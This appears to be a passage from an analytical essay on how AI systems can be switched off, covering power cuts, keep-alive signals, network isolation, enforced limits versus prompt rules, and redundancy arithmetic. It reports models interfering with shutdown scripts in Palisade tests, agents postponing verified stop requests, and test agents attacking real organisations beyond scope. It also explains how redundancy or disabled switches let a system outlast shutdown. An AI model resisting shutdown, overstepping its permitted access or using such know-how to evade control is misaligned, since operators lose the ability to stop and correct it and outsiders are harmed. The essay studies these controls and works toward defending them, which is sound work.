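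But having power over someone isn't the same as controlling everything they do. The slave may spend a free afternoon fishing or sleeping without the master having decided on either. Pettit is also explaining how people lose their freedom, and a lathe has no interests for its operator to ignore, so saying that the operator dominates it adds little to saying that he can stop it. The part of Pettit's account that could apply to a machine, even one that isn't conscious, is the effect of the threat on its behaviour.

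A threat can have this effect only if the machine has information about which behaviour leads to a stop and uses it to select its actions. A lathe cuts the same way whoever is standing beside the button. Jones is like the lathe in this respect, because he doesn't know about the device in his head and can't take it into account when he votes.

The threat of being stopped gives a machine a reason to change its behavior only if stopping would make it do worse at its own goal. Developers who want a machine to comply with shutdown may try to make it indifferent to whether it stays on. If they succeed, the threat gives it no such reason.

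It also matters how likely the operator is to stop the agent. Suppose an agent's goal assigns 10 points to finishing a task by a forbidden shortcut, 8 to finishing it by the permitted route, and 0 to leaving it unfinished. If the operator stops the shortcut with probability p, the shortcut is worth 10(1 − p) points on average, so the permitted route is better once p is above 20%. If the permitted route is worth only 2 points, p has to be above 80%, which is hard to achieve when the operator may be slow to press the switch.

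Finally, the agent must have no easier way to avoid the stop than doing what the operator wants. The restaurant's chef, for example, might cook fish only on the Fridays when the owner is coming to dinner. The train-booking agent that opens a second session before the first one ends is also responding to the prospect of a stop, but not in the way the company intended. If a machine has a stake in staying on, an operator can steer it by threatening to switch it off, but it also has a reason to disable the switch.

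## Power supply as a control

A threat to switch off a machine is only as effective as the means of switching it off. Cutting the electricity is the oldest method, and it is enough to stop a lathe. Some parts of an AI system need continuous power and others don't, and the system may already have changed things on other people's computers. Cutting the power therefore stops only some of what an operator may want to stop.

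### What happens when the current stops

Suppose the train-booking agent runs entirely on one server. Before anyone can use it, the server copies the model's weights from disk into the working memory of its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The model then produces its output a word or part of a word at a time. For each piece, the GPUs read the weights again, along with intermediate results saved from the text so far.

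When somebody unplugs a server, its power supply holds enough charge to run it for perhaps a fiftieth of a second, and then the processors stop mid-calculation. Working memory needs current to keep its contents, so the intermediate results, the unfinished output and the GPUs' copy of the weights usually fade within seconds. The file of weights remains on disk, along with anything else the software had saved.

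When the power comes back, the server can load the weights again. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a fast disk can read in about 20 seconds. Whether the agent then carries on with the booking depends on the software that connects the model to its tools. If that software kept the record of the task only in working memory, the agent has to start again. But developers often have the software save the record after every step so that a crash doesn't waste hours of work, and the agent can then resume almost where it stopped. Developers also save the weights at intervals during training, so a power cut erases only the progress since the last save.

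Cutting power to a server doesn't affect instances running on other servers or call back anything the agent has already sent. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business would have to find out whether it has gone through and whether anyone can still stop it. Similarly, if the agent has been entering wrong addresses in customer records, switching it off prevents further mistakes but doesn't correct the addresses.

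Code can be more troublesome than a payment because it can keep running. If an agent has installed a program on another computer and scheduled it to run every night, the program will still run even if the agent no longer exists.

A badly timed power cut can cause a mistake. Suppose an AI agent pays for a train ticket and the server loses power before it saves the railway's confirmation. The saved record still shows an unpaid ticket, so after the restart the agent buys another. Many payment systems prevent this by giving each order a unique number and ignoring repeats, but an agent may also use systems without this protection.

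### Pausing, shutting down, deleting and undoing

Turning an AI system off can mean any of four things. A pause suspends the computation but keeps working memory powered, so the system can resume where it stopped. A shutdown ends the computation and clears working memory but leaves the weights on disk. Deleting the weights prevents the operator from starting the model again, unless another copy exists. Reversing the system's effects means undoing what it has already done, for example by recovering money it sent, correcting addresses it changed or removing a program it set to run every night.

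People can easily do one of these and assume that another has happened too. Deleting the weights file, for instance, doesn't stop a running instance, because the GPUs have their own copy in working memory. It may not even erase the data, because computers commonly just mark the file's space as free and leave the data on the disk until something overwrites them.

Reversing effects differs from the other three because most of the work happens on machines the operator doesn't own. It can also require information from the system she has just stopped. Gulf News advises businesses to check unfinished transactions and find out whether scheduled work is still active before restarting anything. This is much easier if the agent's records have survived, which is a reason not to wipe the server in a panic.

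### Batteries and controlled stops

Data centres, like laptops, can keep running after someone cuts the mains power. The Indian Express (2026) lists their backup systems, which save their work in an outage, among the obstacles to an AI kill switch. Typically, batteries supply power for some minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. Using spare components to keep a system going when others fail is called redundancy.

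A data centre may keep running for a day or more after the electricity company disconnects it. To stop it at once, somebody has to cut the supply between the batteries and the servers. Some data centres have an emergency button that does this, but anyone who wants to stop the machines must be able to reach it or persuade someone in the building to press it.

Even when an operator can cut the power instantly, it isn't always the safest thing to do. The international standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop:

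- **Category 0:** the power to the motors and other moving parts goes off immediately.
- **Category 1:** the control system brings the machine to rest under power, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the control system brings the machine to rest and the power stays on.

For an emergency stop, the standard allows only categories 0 and 1. Cutting the power is enough to stop a small drill. A heavy lathe spindle may keep turning for some time after the power is cut, whereas its motor could have braked it in a few seconds. Cutting the power is more dangerous with a crane that lifts scrap steel with an electromagnet, because the crane drops the steel as soon as the magnet loses power.

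The standard concerns moving machinery, but computers have rough equivalents. Pulling the plug is like a category 0 stop. The shutdown command is closer to category 1, since it gives programs time to save files before the power goes off. A pause resembles category 2. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, an orderly stop will probably leave the data in less disorder than pulling the plug.

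A category 1 stop works only if the control system keeps working until the machine is at rest. Engineers can build and test a lathe's brakes with that in mind. With an AI agent, the software that carries out the orderly stop may be software that the operator no longer trusts, and the agent can keep sending messages until the stop is complete. Cutting the power immediately doesn't depend on that software. One compromise is to disconnect the network first, let the server save its records, and then cut the power. This also lets investigators copy the working memory, which might show what the agent was doing.

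### Signals that stop a machine and signals that keep it going

An operator who is not standing next to a machine needs a signal to stop it. A kill signal has to arrive for the machine to stop. A keep-alive signal is sent repeatedly while the machine is supposed to run, and the machine stops when the signal no longer arrives. Many lawnmowers use a mechanical version of the keep-alive signal. The user has to hold down a lever, so if she trips and lets go, the blade stops.

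The difference shows when something goes wrong with the link between the operator and the machine:

| What happens | With a kill signal | With a keep-alive signal |
|---|---|---|
| The link works and the operator wants a stop | The machine stops | The machine stops when the next message is overdue |
| The link breaks and the operator wants a stop | The machine keeps running | The machine stops |
| The link breaks and the operator wants the machine to run | The machine keeps running | The machine stops |
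| An intruder blocks the messages | The operator can't stop the machine | The intruder stops the machine |
| An intruder forges the messages | The intruder stops the machine | The operator can't stop the machine |

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault or a lost signal brings the system to a harmless state, usually a stop. If the link breaks, a keep-alive signal is fail-safe but a kill signal isn't. A properly wired red stop button on a lathe is also fail-safe. Current flows through the button while the lathe runs, and pressing the button breaks the circuit and stops the lathe. A wire coming loose has the same effect. If the button instead worked by completing a circuit, a loose wire would disable it, and the machinist might not find out until she needed it.

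Mains electricity is rather like a keep-alive signal because a simple machine stops without it, which makes unplugging the machine a dependable way to stop it. Unplugging is no longer dependable if the machine has a backup battery, which supplies current after the operator has cut off the mains.

Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed to Hall that manufacturers could build a keep-alive signal into every data-centre chip. "Every minute, some message must come in," he said, and if it doesn't come from the authorities, the system doesn't operate. This would let the authorities stop an AI system without knowing where it was running. If they withheld the message from every chip, any stolen copy of a model running on these chips would stop along with the legitimate ones. Disconnecting the chips from the network wouldn't help the thief, because then no messages would arrive.

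In a working version, the message sent every minute would need a cryptographic signature for the chip to check, so that only the authorities could produce a valid message. Each message would also need a date or serial number, since otherwise somebody could record one and replay it forever. The designers would then have to decide how many missing messages to tolerate. Suppose one message in a million is lost, independently of the others. If each chip stopped after one missing message, about 144 chips would stop by mistake every day in a data centre with 100,000 chips. If each chip stopped only after three missing messages in a row, such accidents would almost disappear, but the authorities would have to wait up to three minutes for a stop instead of one.

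Chips already in data centres don't work like this and would keep running. The Indian Express reports that redesigning GPUs to include a switch could take years, because manufacturers would have to do it without making the chips perform worse. It also raises the concern that hackers could take over a kill switch. In Nitzberg's design, someone who blocked the messages could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. A thief who stole the key that signs the messages could keep a dangerous system running after the authorities tried to stop it. These problems are serious, but they don't show that the proposal is unworkable, since browsers and banks already rely on secret signing keys.

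### Cutting the network

The train-booking agent was easy to unplug because all of it ran on one server. But companies often run only the connecting software on their own computers, while the model runs in its developer's data centre. They can't cut the power there, but they can disconnect their software from the model.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports its central recommendation that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. This may have little to do with the power supply. According to Gulf News, the NCSC says that stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may need to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

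If a technician stops the agent's process on one computer, a second process that the agent started elsewhere can still send requests to the model and carry out the replies. Cutting the link to the model stops both processes, since neither can get its next instruction. But it doesn't stop an ordinary program that the agent wrote earlier, which doesn't need the model to run. Restricting the network keeps that program from reaching anything outside, although the program may still damage files on the computer where it runs. The restriction also makes it harder for the agent to continue by connecting to another company's model.

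An organisation can make these cuts much easier by preparing for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes advice to deny agents network connections by default and allow only those a task requires. The NCSC also wants organisations, where possible, to keep the computers that run the agent separate from those that run the model. Technicians then have a definite connection to cut and a list of outside systems to check afterwards. The technology news site DIGIT reports that, for particularly risky work, the NCSC considers it most robust to run the agent in an isolated and disconnected environment, with its tools and information downloaded in advance. Such an agent could do much less, and the one that books trains could not pay the railway.

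The NCSC also asks organisations to make it easy for outsiders to tell where an agent's activity comes from. This helps stop a misbehaving agent, because the first person to notice it may be the owner of a website it is attacking, who needs to know whom to contact.

### From one server to every copy

A company that has kept a model's weights to itself can in principle stop all of its instances, even if they run in dozens of data centres. There is no single plug, but the company could send a shutdown command to every server. To do that, it needs a working network and an accurate list of the servers, including any it rents from other companies. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who told Hall that a local shutdown means unplugging a cable, thinks local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen so far.

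Some developers publish their model's weights, so anyone can download and run the model, and a thief could do the same with stolen weights. The developer can then shut down its own service, and even delete its own weights, without affecting the other copies. Cutting the power would still stop each of those copies, but that control belongs to whoever owns the computer, and the developer may not know who that is.

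Copies of a large model would be somewhat easier to find than copies of a small one. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs about 1,000 gigabytes of working memory, far more than a home computer has, so investigators could concentrate on places with a lot of specialised hardware. They would have little chance of finding every copy of a model small enough to run on a gaming PC.

Vermeer bases his view that a global cut-off would be almost impossible on a more extreme case. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he imagines an AI system that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Such a system might be able to run without human maintainers, in which case premise 1 of the switch argument would already be false. He examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and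 at short notice.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse would produce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which could ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and data centres may have better shielding than most buildings. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might well mistake this for an attack and retaliate. If the authorities know which computers to target, he thinks they would do better to cut the power to a cluster of data centres or a region.

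Shutting down the internet would leave the computers running but could keep the copies from spreading further or coordinating. One way to attempt this is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates the website names people use into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. However, many other computers store the addresses temporarily, so most lookups would keep working for up to a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

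Another way is to disconnect the physical network. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Some traffic would still get through, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to find and remove every copy, without the internet to help them organise the search.

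His third option is to release other software against the rogue system. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing capacity that the rogue system needs. Another kind, hunter/killer AI, would find and delete copies of the rogue system. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two measures, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer might have to be as independent as its target to defeat it, and people could then lose control of the hunter too. Ideally the vermin would have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but he points out that the rogue system might find the switch and use it first.

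Vermeer's analysis gives good reason to doubt that one government alone could stop a widely distributed AI system in an emergency. It is weaker evidence about what many governments could do together, because he deliberately left out measures that need lengthy coordination, as well as local ones such as cutting the power to data centres. He suggests that planning in advance could make rapid local, regional and national responses possible. A global shutdown of that sort would consist of many local ones, each perhaps as simple as unplugging a cable. But people would have to know which cables to unplug, and unplug them all before the system could copy itself back.

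## Software rules as a control

A company that doesn't want its AI agent to send payments will normally give it a rule rather than switch it off. Under premise 2 of the switch argument, changing the rules is another way of stopping a machine. But a "rule" can be a limit that other software or hardware enforces, an instruction that the model receives as text, or a disposition that the model acquired in training, and only the enforced limit is an external control.

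### One ban in three forms

A company might use an agent to check each invoice against the order and enter it in the accounts. It might still want a person to make every payment.

The company can enforce this through its bank. It asks the bank for a login that can view the account but can't send money, and gives the agent that login. If the model outputs a payment order, the connecting software passes it on, and the bank's computer checks the login's permissions and rejects the order. The limit works equally well whatever led the model to produce the order, whether it misread an invoice or a fraudster tricked it.

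The company could instead write "Do not send payments" in the model's prompt, the text it receives as input. Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, while the person using the agent types requests into a user prompt. The model processes both together, along with the invoices. This instruction makes a payment order much less likely, but nothing checks the output against it, and other text, such as an invoice marked "final demand, pay today", may make a payment order more likely.

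The company can't control a model's disposition unless it trains its own models. In training, a developer can reward a model whenever it asks a person before spending money, and adjust the weights until it nearly always asks. The resulting disposition stays with the model wherever it is used and can cover situations for which nobody wrote an instruction. But developers have to infer the disposition from tests because they can't read it off the weights, and it may fail in a situation unlike any they tested. Written instructions also depend on training, because a model follows them only to the extent that it was trained to.

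An enforced limit can be narrower than it sounds. A login that can't make payments doesn't stop an agent from emailing the accounts department and asking someone to pay. The limit also works only if the agent can't change it. If the same login let the agent edit its own permissions, the ban on payments would hold only as long as the agent left the settings alone, and the company would still be relying on the agent's disposition.

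Instructions are better than permissions for steering a machine. The bank can block all payments or cap their size, but it can't apply a rule such as "pay nobody new, but if the heating company threatens to cut us off, ring Maria". Most companies will want both and will reserve enforced limits for things that must never happen.

A shutdown command can also take any of these forms. Pressing a stop button on the invoice agent's web page might make the operating system end the agent's process, which stops the agent whatever the model was about to output. The same button might only add the words "Stop now" to the model's next input, and the agent then stops if the model responds by ending the task. If there is no button, the company may rely on the developer having trained the model to stop whenever a user objects to what it is doing.

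Someone looking at an agent's stop button can't tell whether it ends the process or sends the agent a message asking it to stop. The message has the advantage of letting a cooperative agent finish the entry it is writing, as in a category 1 stop. A careful designer might send the message first and have the operating system end the process 30 seconds later, whatever the agent has done by then.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

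Several groups have tested what language models do when a stop depends partly on them. The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model simple maths problems on a computer where it could run commands. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down, which would leave the problems unfinished. The shutdown program was on the same computer, so the model could interfere with it.

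OpenAI's o3, the company's most capable model at the time, interfered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. The researchers then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run. Grok 3 and two versions of Claude 4 never interfered, even without the instruction.

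Some readers objected that the models had conflicting orders, since they couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. So the researchers told the models to allow a shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", but Codex-mini, an OpenAI model for programming, still prevented it in 47% of runs. Moving the instruction from the user prompt to the system prompt made interference more common, although OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt priority. The researchers couldn't explain this. Interference also became more common when they warned the models that they would "never run again", but the researchers thought the models probably recognised such an implausible warning as fiction.

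Palisade's later paper covers thirteen models and, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes how much the wording of the instructions mattered. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user prompt included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when they said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

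That is a very large effect for one sentence. By contrast, nothing in the invoice agent's prompt could change how the bank handles a payment order from a view-only login.

In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, ran a small independent replication of Palisade's test on OpenAI's o4-mini, with an instruction in the system prompt to allow shutdown. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 22%, so the two results are roughly compatible.

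### Survival drive or unclear instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes these results to the models being unable to tell which instruction mattered more. News coverage often described the results instead as a sign that AI models want to survive.

The DeepMind researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. To comply, the model had to ask for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. They counted anything else as non-compliance, even an attempt to hand in the answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference. By this strict measure, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. When the researchers warned it in advance that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, the figure rose to 84%.

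They then told Gemini that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others and that it should keep asking for problems. The second part mattered because the model had sometimes issued no command, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they added that a newer model would replace Gemini after its deletion, which should have triggered a survival drive if it had one. The same wording produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs. Even without the clearer wording, all three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

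Gemini's written reasoning also supports this. It included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89% of those with one. The DeepMind researchers concluded that the models were misguidedly trying to finish their task. They see this more as an accident risk than as evidence that models pursue their own aims, although they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

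Palisade's researchers agree with much of this. They say they never attributed the behaviour to a general survival motive and that a drive to complete tasks explains a good deal of it. That slightly understates their 2025 post, in which they took the "never run again" result to suggest survival-oriented behaviour in some circumstances. But they point out that giving shutdown explicit priority didn't eliminate resistance in every model, and that ambiguity doesn't explain why an instruction worked less well in the system prompt. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own set-up and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's.

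Developers train such models on large numbers of problems that a program can mark automatically. A commenter on Schlatter and colleagues' post suggested that the models may resist shutdown because they still act as if their work will be marked. When the commenter rewrote the prompt as a marking scheme that gave a model points for allowing the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 of 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini, and to 1 of 100 for codex-mini. If this explanation is right, the tendency to keep working comes from training, and unclear wording in the prompt only fails to stop it.

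The BlueDot participant also tried DeepMind's wording and saw no resistance in 100 runs of o4-mini. That is encouraging, but a model that resists 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 100 runs. DeepMind saw no resistance in 1,000 runs, which lowers the 3% figure to 0.3% for that wording in that test.

Whether models have a survival drive or a habit of finishing tasks matters a great deal for predictions about later models. It matters less to the company with the invoice agent, because on either account, whether the agent obeys a written stop depends on how the prompt is phrased. The DeepMind researchers warn that users can't easily write instructions to fit every situation an agent may meet.

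### Stop requests that a model can check

A model that is told to stop, rather than unplugged, also has to distinguish the operator's request from a stranger's, and both arrive as text. If a supplier writes "cease all work immediately" at the bottom of an invoice, the model should ignore it.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven current models respond to a request to stop. It took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, cut each one off at some point, and inserted the request. The model could ask for a check of the request's cryptographic signature to confirm that it came from the trusted operator. The test used 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request and ten stopping points per task, for a total of 63,000 evaluations across the seven models.

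The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, both standard sets of test tasks. On SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions with real software developers, they failed in 1.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of cases on all three, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model with published weights, failed in 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

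In an earlier round, the researchers sent the same requests as plain text, with no way to check them. They also planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during their work. The right response to these fake requests was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check available | Stopped for a planted request |
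|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models had no signature to check, those that obeyed most readily were mostly also the easiest to fool. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. When it could check a signature, it obeyed every genuine request. The signature may not explain all of this improvement, because the earlier round also used fewer stopping points and left out a reminder.

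A valid signature does not guarantee a stop either. In the SWE-chat sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had asked for the check and received confirmation. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed one request and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. When warned that it had used 95% of its text allowance and must stop, the same model instead wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

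The test covers only how a model replies after it receives a request. Biyani and colleagues blocked any commands the models issued. They also point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it talked its operator out of sending the request.

### From the test to the workplace

Palisade Research itself describes most research of this kind as "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Thorstad adds that the maths test involved no serious harm, that it was a single task, and that most of the trouble came from Grok 4. Grok 4 did cause most of the trouble when the instruction was in the user prompt, but o4-mini's 23.4% came with the instruction in the system prompt, where a company would normally put a standing rule for its agent.

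Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts from the two standard sets of tasks averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. Those from SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave a sample of transcripts from real use. The SWE-chat result of 1.4% is therefore probably the better guide to how programming agents respond at work, though it may not apply to an agent that handles invoices.

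There is less evidence from actual use. Fortune (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases, or about 0.4%, in which a system acted against its user's intentions or took deceptive or covert action. These cases cover far more than ignoring a request to stop, and the rate applies to ordinary use only if the transcripts are typical. According to Fortune, some models blackmailed officials and leaked secrets in Anthropic's experiments, but the company had not seen Claude do so in real deployment.

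On these figures, a company can expect a good current model to stop nearly every time it gets a clear and verified request. That may well be enough for an agent that only files invoices. If one failure in a few hundred would be a disaster, the company needs a way to end the process without relying on the model.

### Limits that were missing

In two incidents that came to light in July 2026, the people running the tests thought their agents were more restricted than they really were. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that the company began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The company checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

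In these six runs, the model's task was to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the earliest incidents happened in April and nobody noticed them until the review in July.

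The sentence about internet access described an enforced limit, not a ban, and the description was false. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it told its agent that the bank login worked only with play money when the login could send real payments. An agent that relied on this might send a real payment believing it was an exercise, so a false statement about a limit can be worse than no statement. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had said they had internet access.

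The remaining control was the models' usual safety training. They ran without the monitoring and classifiers (separate programs that detect and block misuse) that accompany Anthropic's public releases. When signs emerged that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped, but only after it had broken into a real system. Anthropic sees this as a hint that more advanced models respond better, but cautions that it was not a controlled comparison.

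The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had not even stated a limit. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

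Mythos 5's rate of about one in five is startling, but the conditions were unusual. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge seem unsolvable within the intended scope, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. No agent broke out of its sandbox, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports.

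AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people intend, needed such an instruction. The agents did break other people's rules. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, confirmed that some of their actions violated its terms of service, and one agent got past some network restrictions there. But in AISI's own set-up, only the agents' own disposition could have kept them from targeting outsiders. The invoice company would be in the same position if it gave its agent a login that could send money, because the agent needed to check balances, and the company never mentioned payments.

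On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, without needing the agents' agreement. They still had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. AISI now plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, on the principle that containment shouldn't depend on "the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

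## How a system keeps running when part of it fails

AISI's staff stopped their agents by ending every run. If they had missed one machine, the agent on it would have kept running alone. Engineers call it a partial failure when some components of a system break down or are switched off while others keep working.

Whether a partial failure stops the whole system depends on which component fails. A lathe keeps cutting when its work light burns out, but it stops when its motor does. The motor is a single point of failure, a component without which the system can't run. Hospitals, banks and telephone companies pay a lot to eliminate single points of failure, with good reason, and they mostly do it by adding redundancy. But a server loses power whether a fuse blows or an operator unplugs it, so a backup server that keeps a service running after a blown fuse will tend to keep it running when an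 operator tries to shut it down.

Designers also decide what a system should do after a fault. A fail-safe design usually stops the system, whereas a fail-operational design keeps it working. A nuclear power station needs both. If something goes wrong, the control rods should enter the core and end the chain reaction, but the cooling pumps should keep running because the fuel gives off heat long afterwards.

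### What goes on running

Sometimes a spare takes over. Suppose the train-booking service runs on one server while a second stands by with a copy of the saved records. If the first loses power, the second resumes the half-finished bookings a few seconds later, and customers may not notice. If someone unplugs the first server to stop an agent running there, the agent continues on the second.

A system may also continue in a degraded form. If a service normally uses ten servers and loses four, the other six can still answer requests, but more slowly. Degraded operation can be worse than stopping completely. An agent that has lost its connection to the fare-comparison sites but can still pay might buy the first ticket it finds.

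The most troublesome case for an off-switch is when the controlling part fails but the controlled part keeps working. The controlling part may be a sensor, a communication link, a monitor or the switch itself. If a thermostat jams in the "on" position, the boiler keeps heating the house, and the owner may not find out until she is too hot. Similarly, if the program that monitors an AI agent crashes, the agent can still do everything it could before, and the operator's screen may still show the last thing the program recorded.

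### How many servers an operator has to stop

NDTV Profit reports that advanced AI models run on clusters, groups of computers that work together, and that engineers design these clusters so that the failure of one part doesn't stop the whole. Shutting down the hardware in one country often leaves the work running in another. The fewer of its computers a system needs, the harder it is to shut down this way.

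A system that works as long as at least k of its n components work is a k-out-of-n system. If each component keeps working with probability q, independently of the others, the system keeps working with probability

P = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i components out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly i components are still working.

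Suppose an agent's software runs on ten servers, and an operator tries to cut them all off. Each cut independently succeeds with probability 0.95. If the agent needs only one server to keep running, all ten cuts must succeed to stop it. The chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the agent survives with probability of about 0.40. If the agent needs three servers, it survives only when at least three cuts fail. The chances that none, one or two fail are 0.5987, 0.3151 and 0.0746, so the agent's chance of surviving is about 0.012.

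A method that stops one server 95% of the time is a poor way to stop a system of ten servers when any one of them can keep it running. To have a 99% chance of stopping all ten, the operator needs the method to work on each server about 99.9% of the time. For a thousand servers, she needs about 99.999%.

The same formula gives how much the company benefits from its spare servers. Suppose each server is down 1% of the time, again independently of the others.

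| Servers the system needs | Chance that faults have stopped it | Chance that it survives the operator's attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 9.6% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Any eight | 0.011% | About 1 in 600 million |
| Any three | About 1 in 200 trillion | 1.2% |
| Any one | Practically zero | 40% |

Redundancy always makes a system harder to shut down, but the first few spares make it only slightly harder. A system that needs eight of its ten servers is down hundreds of times less often than one that needs all ten, and the operator can still stop it almost every time. Shutdown becomes unreliable only when a small fraction of the servers can keep the system running.

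An AI agent can often keep running when part of its system fails, which makes it harder to switch off. One ordinary server can run the software that connects a model to its tools. A single instance of a very large model may need several servers, so losing one of them stops that instance. But if a company runs a thousand instances, the agent's software can use any of the other 999.

The calculation also holds only if the cuts succeed or fail independently. If all ten servers drew their power through one breaker, and that breaker opened 95% of the time, the agent would survive with probability 0.05 instead of 0.40. The shared breaker is a single point of failure, which data-centre designers try to remove, but it would help an operator who needed to shut the agent down quickly.

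A second round of cuts would help if the first ones failed by chance. Each server would then have a 0.0025 probability of still running, and the agent's chance of survival would fall from 40% to about 2.5%. But a server that survived because it was missing from the operator's list will survive the second round too.

### Two breakers that stuck together

An operator can use redundancy too, by fitting a second switch. Two breakers in series carry the same current, so opening either one stops the machine. Accidental stops also become more likely, because either breaker can cut the power by mistake.

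Suppose each breaker fails to open one time in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But breakers from the same factory, in the same dusty room and under the care of the same technicians, are rarely independent. If a fraction β of each breaker's failures comes from a cause that disables both, and p is the chance that one breaker fails, the chance that both fail is roughly

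βp + ((1 − β)p)².

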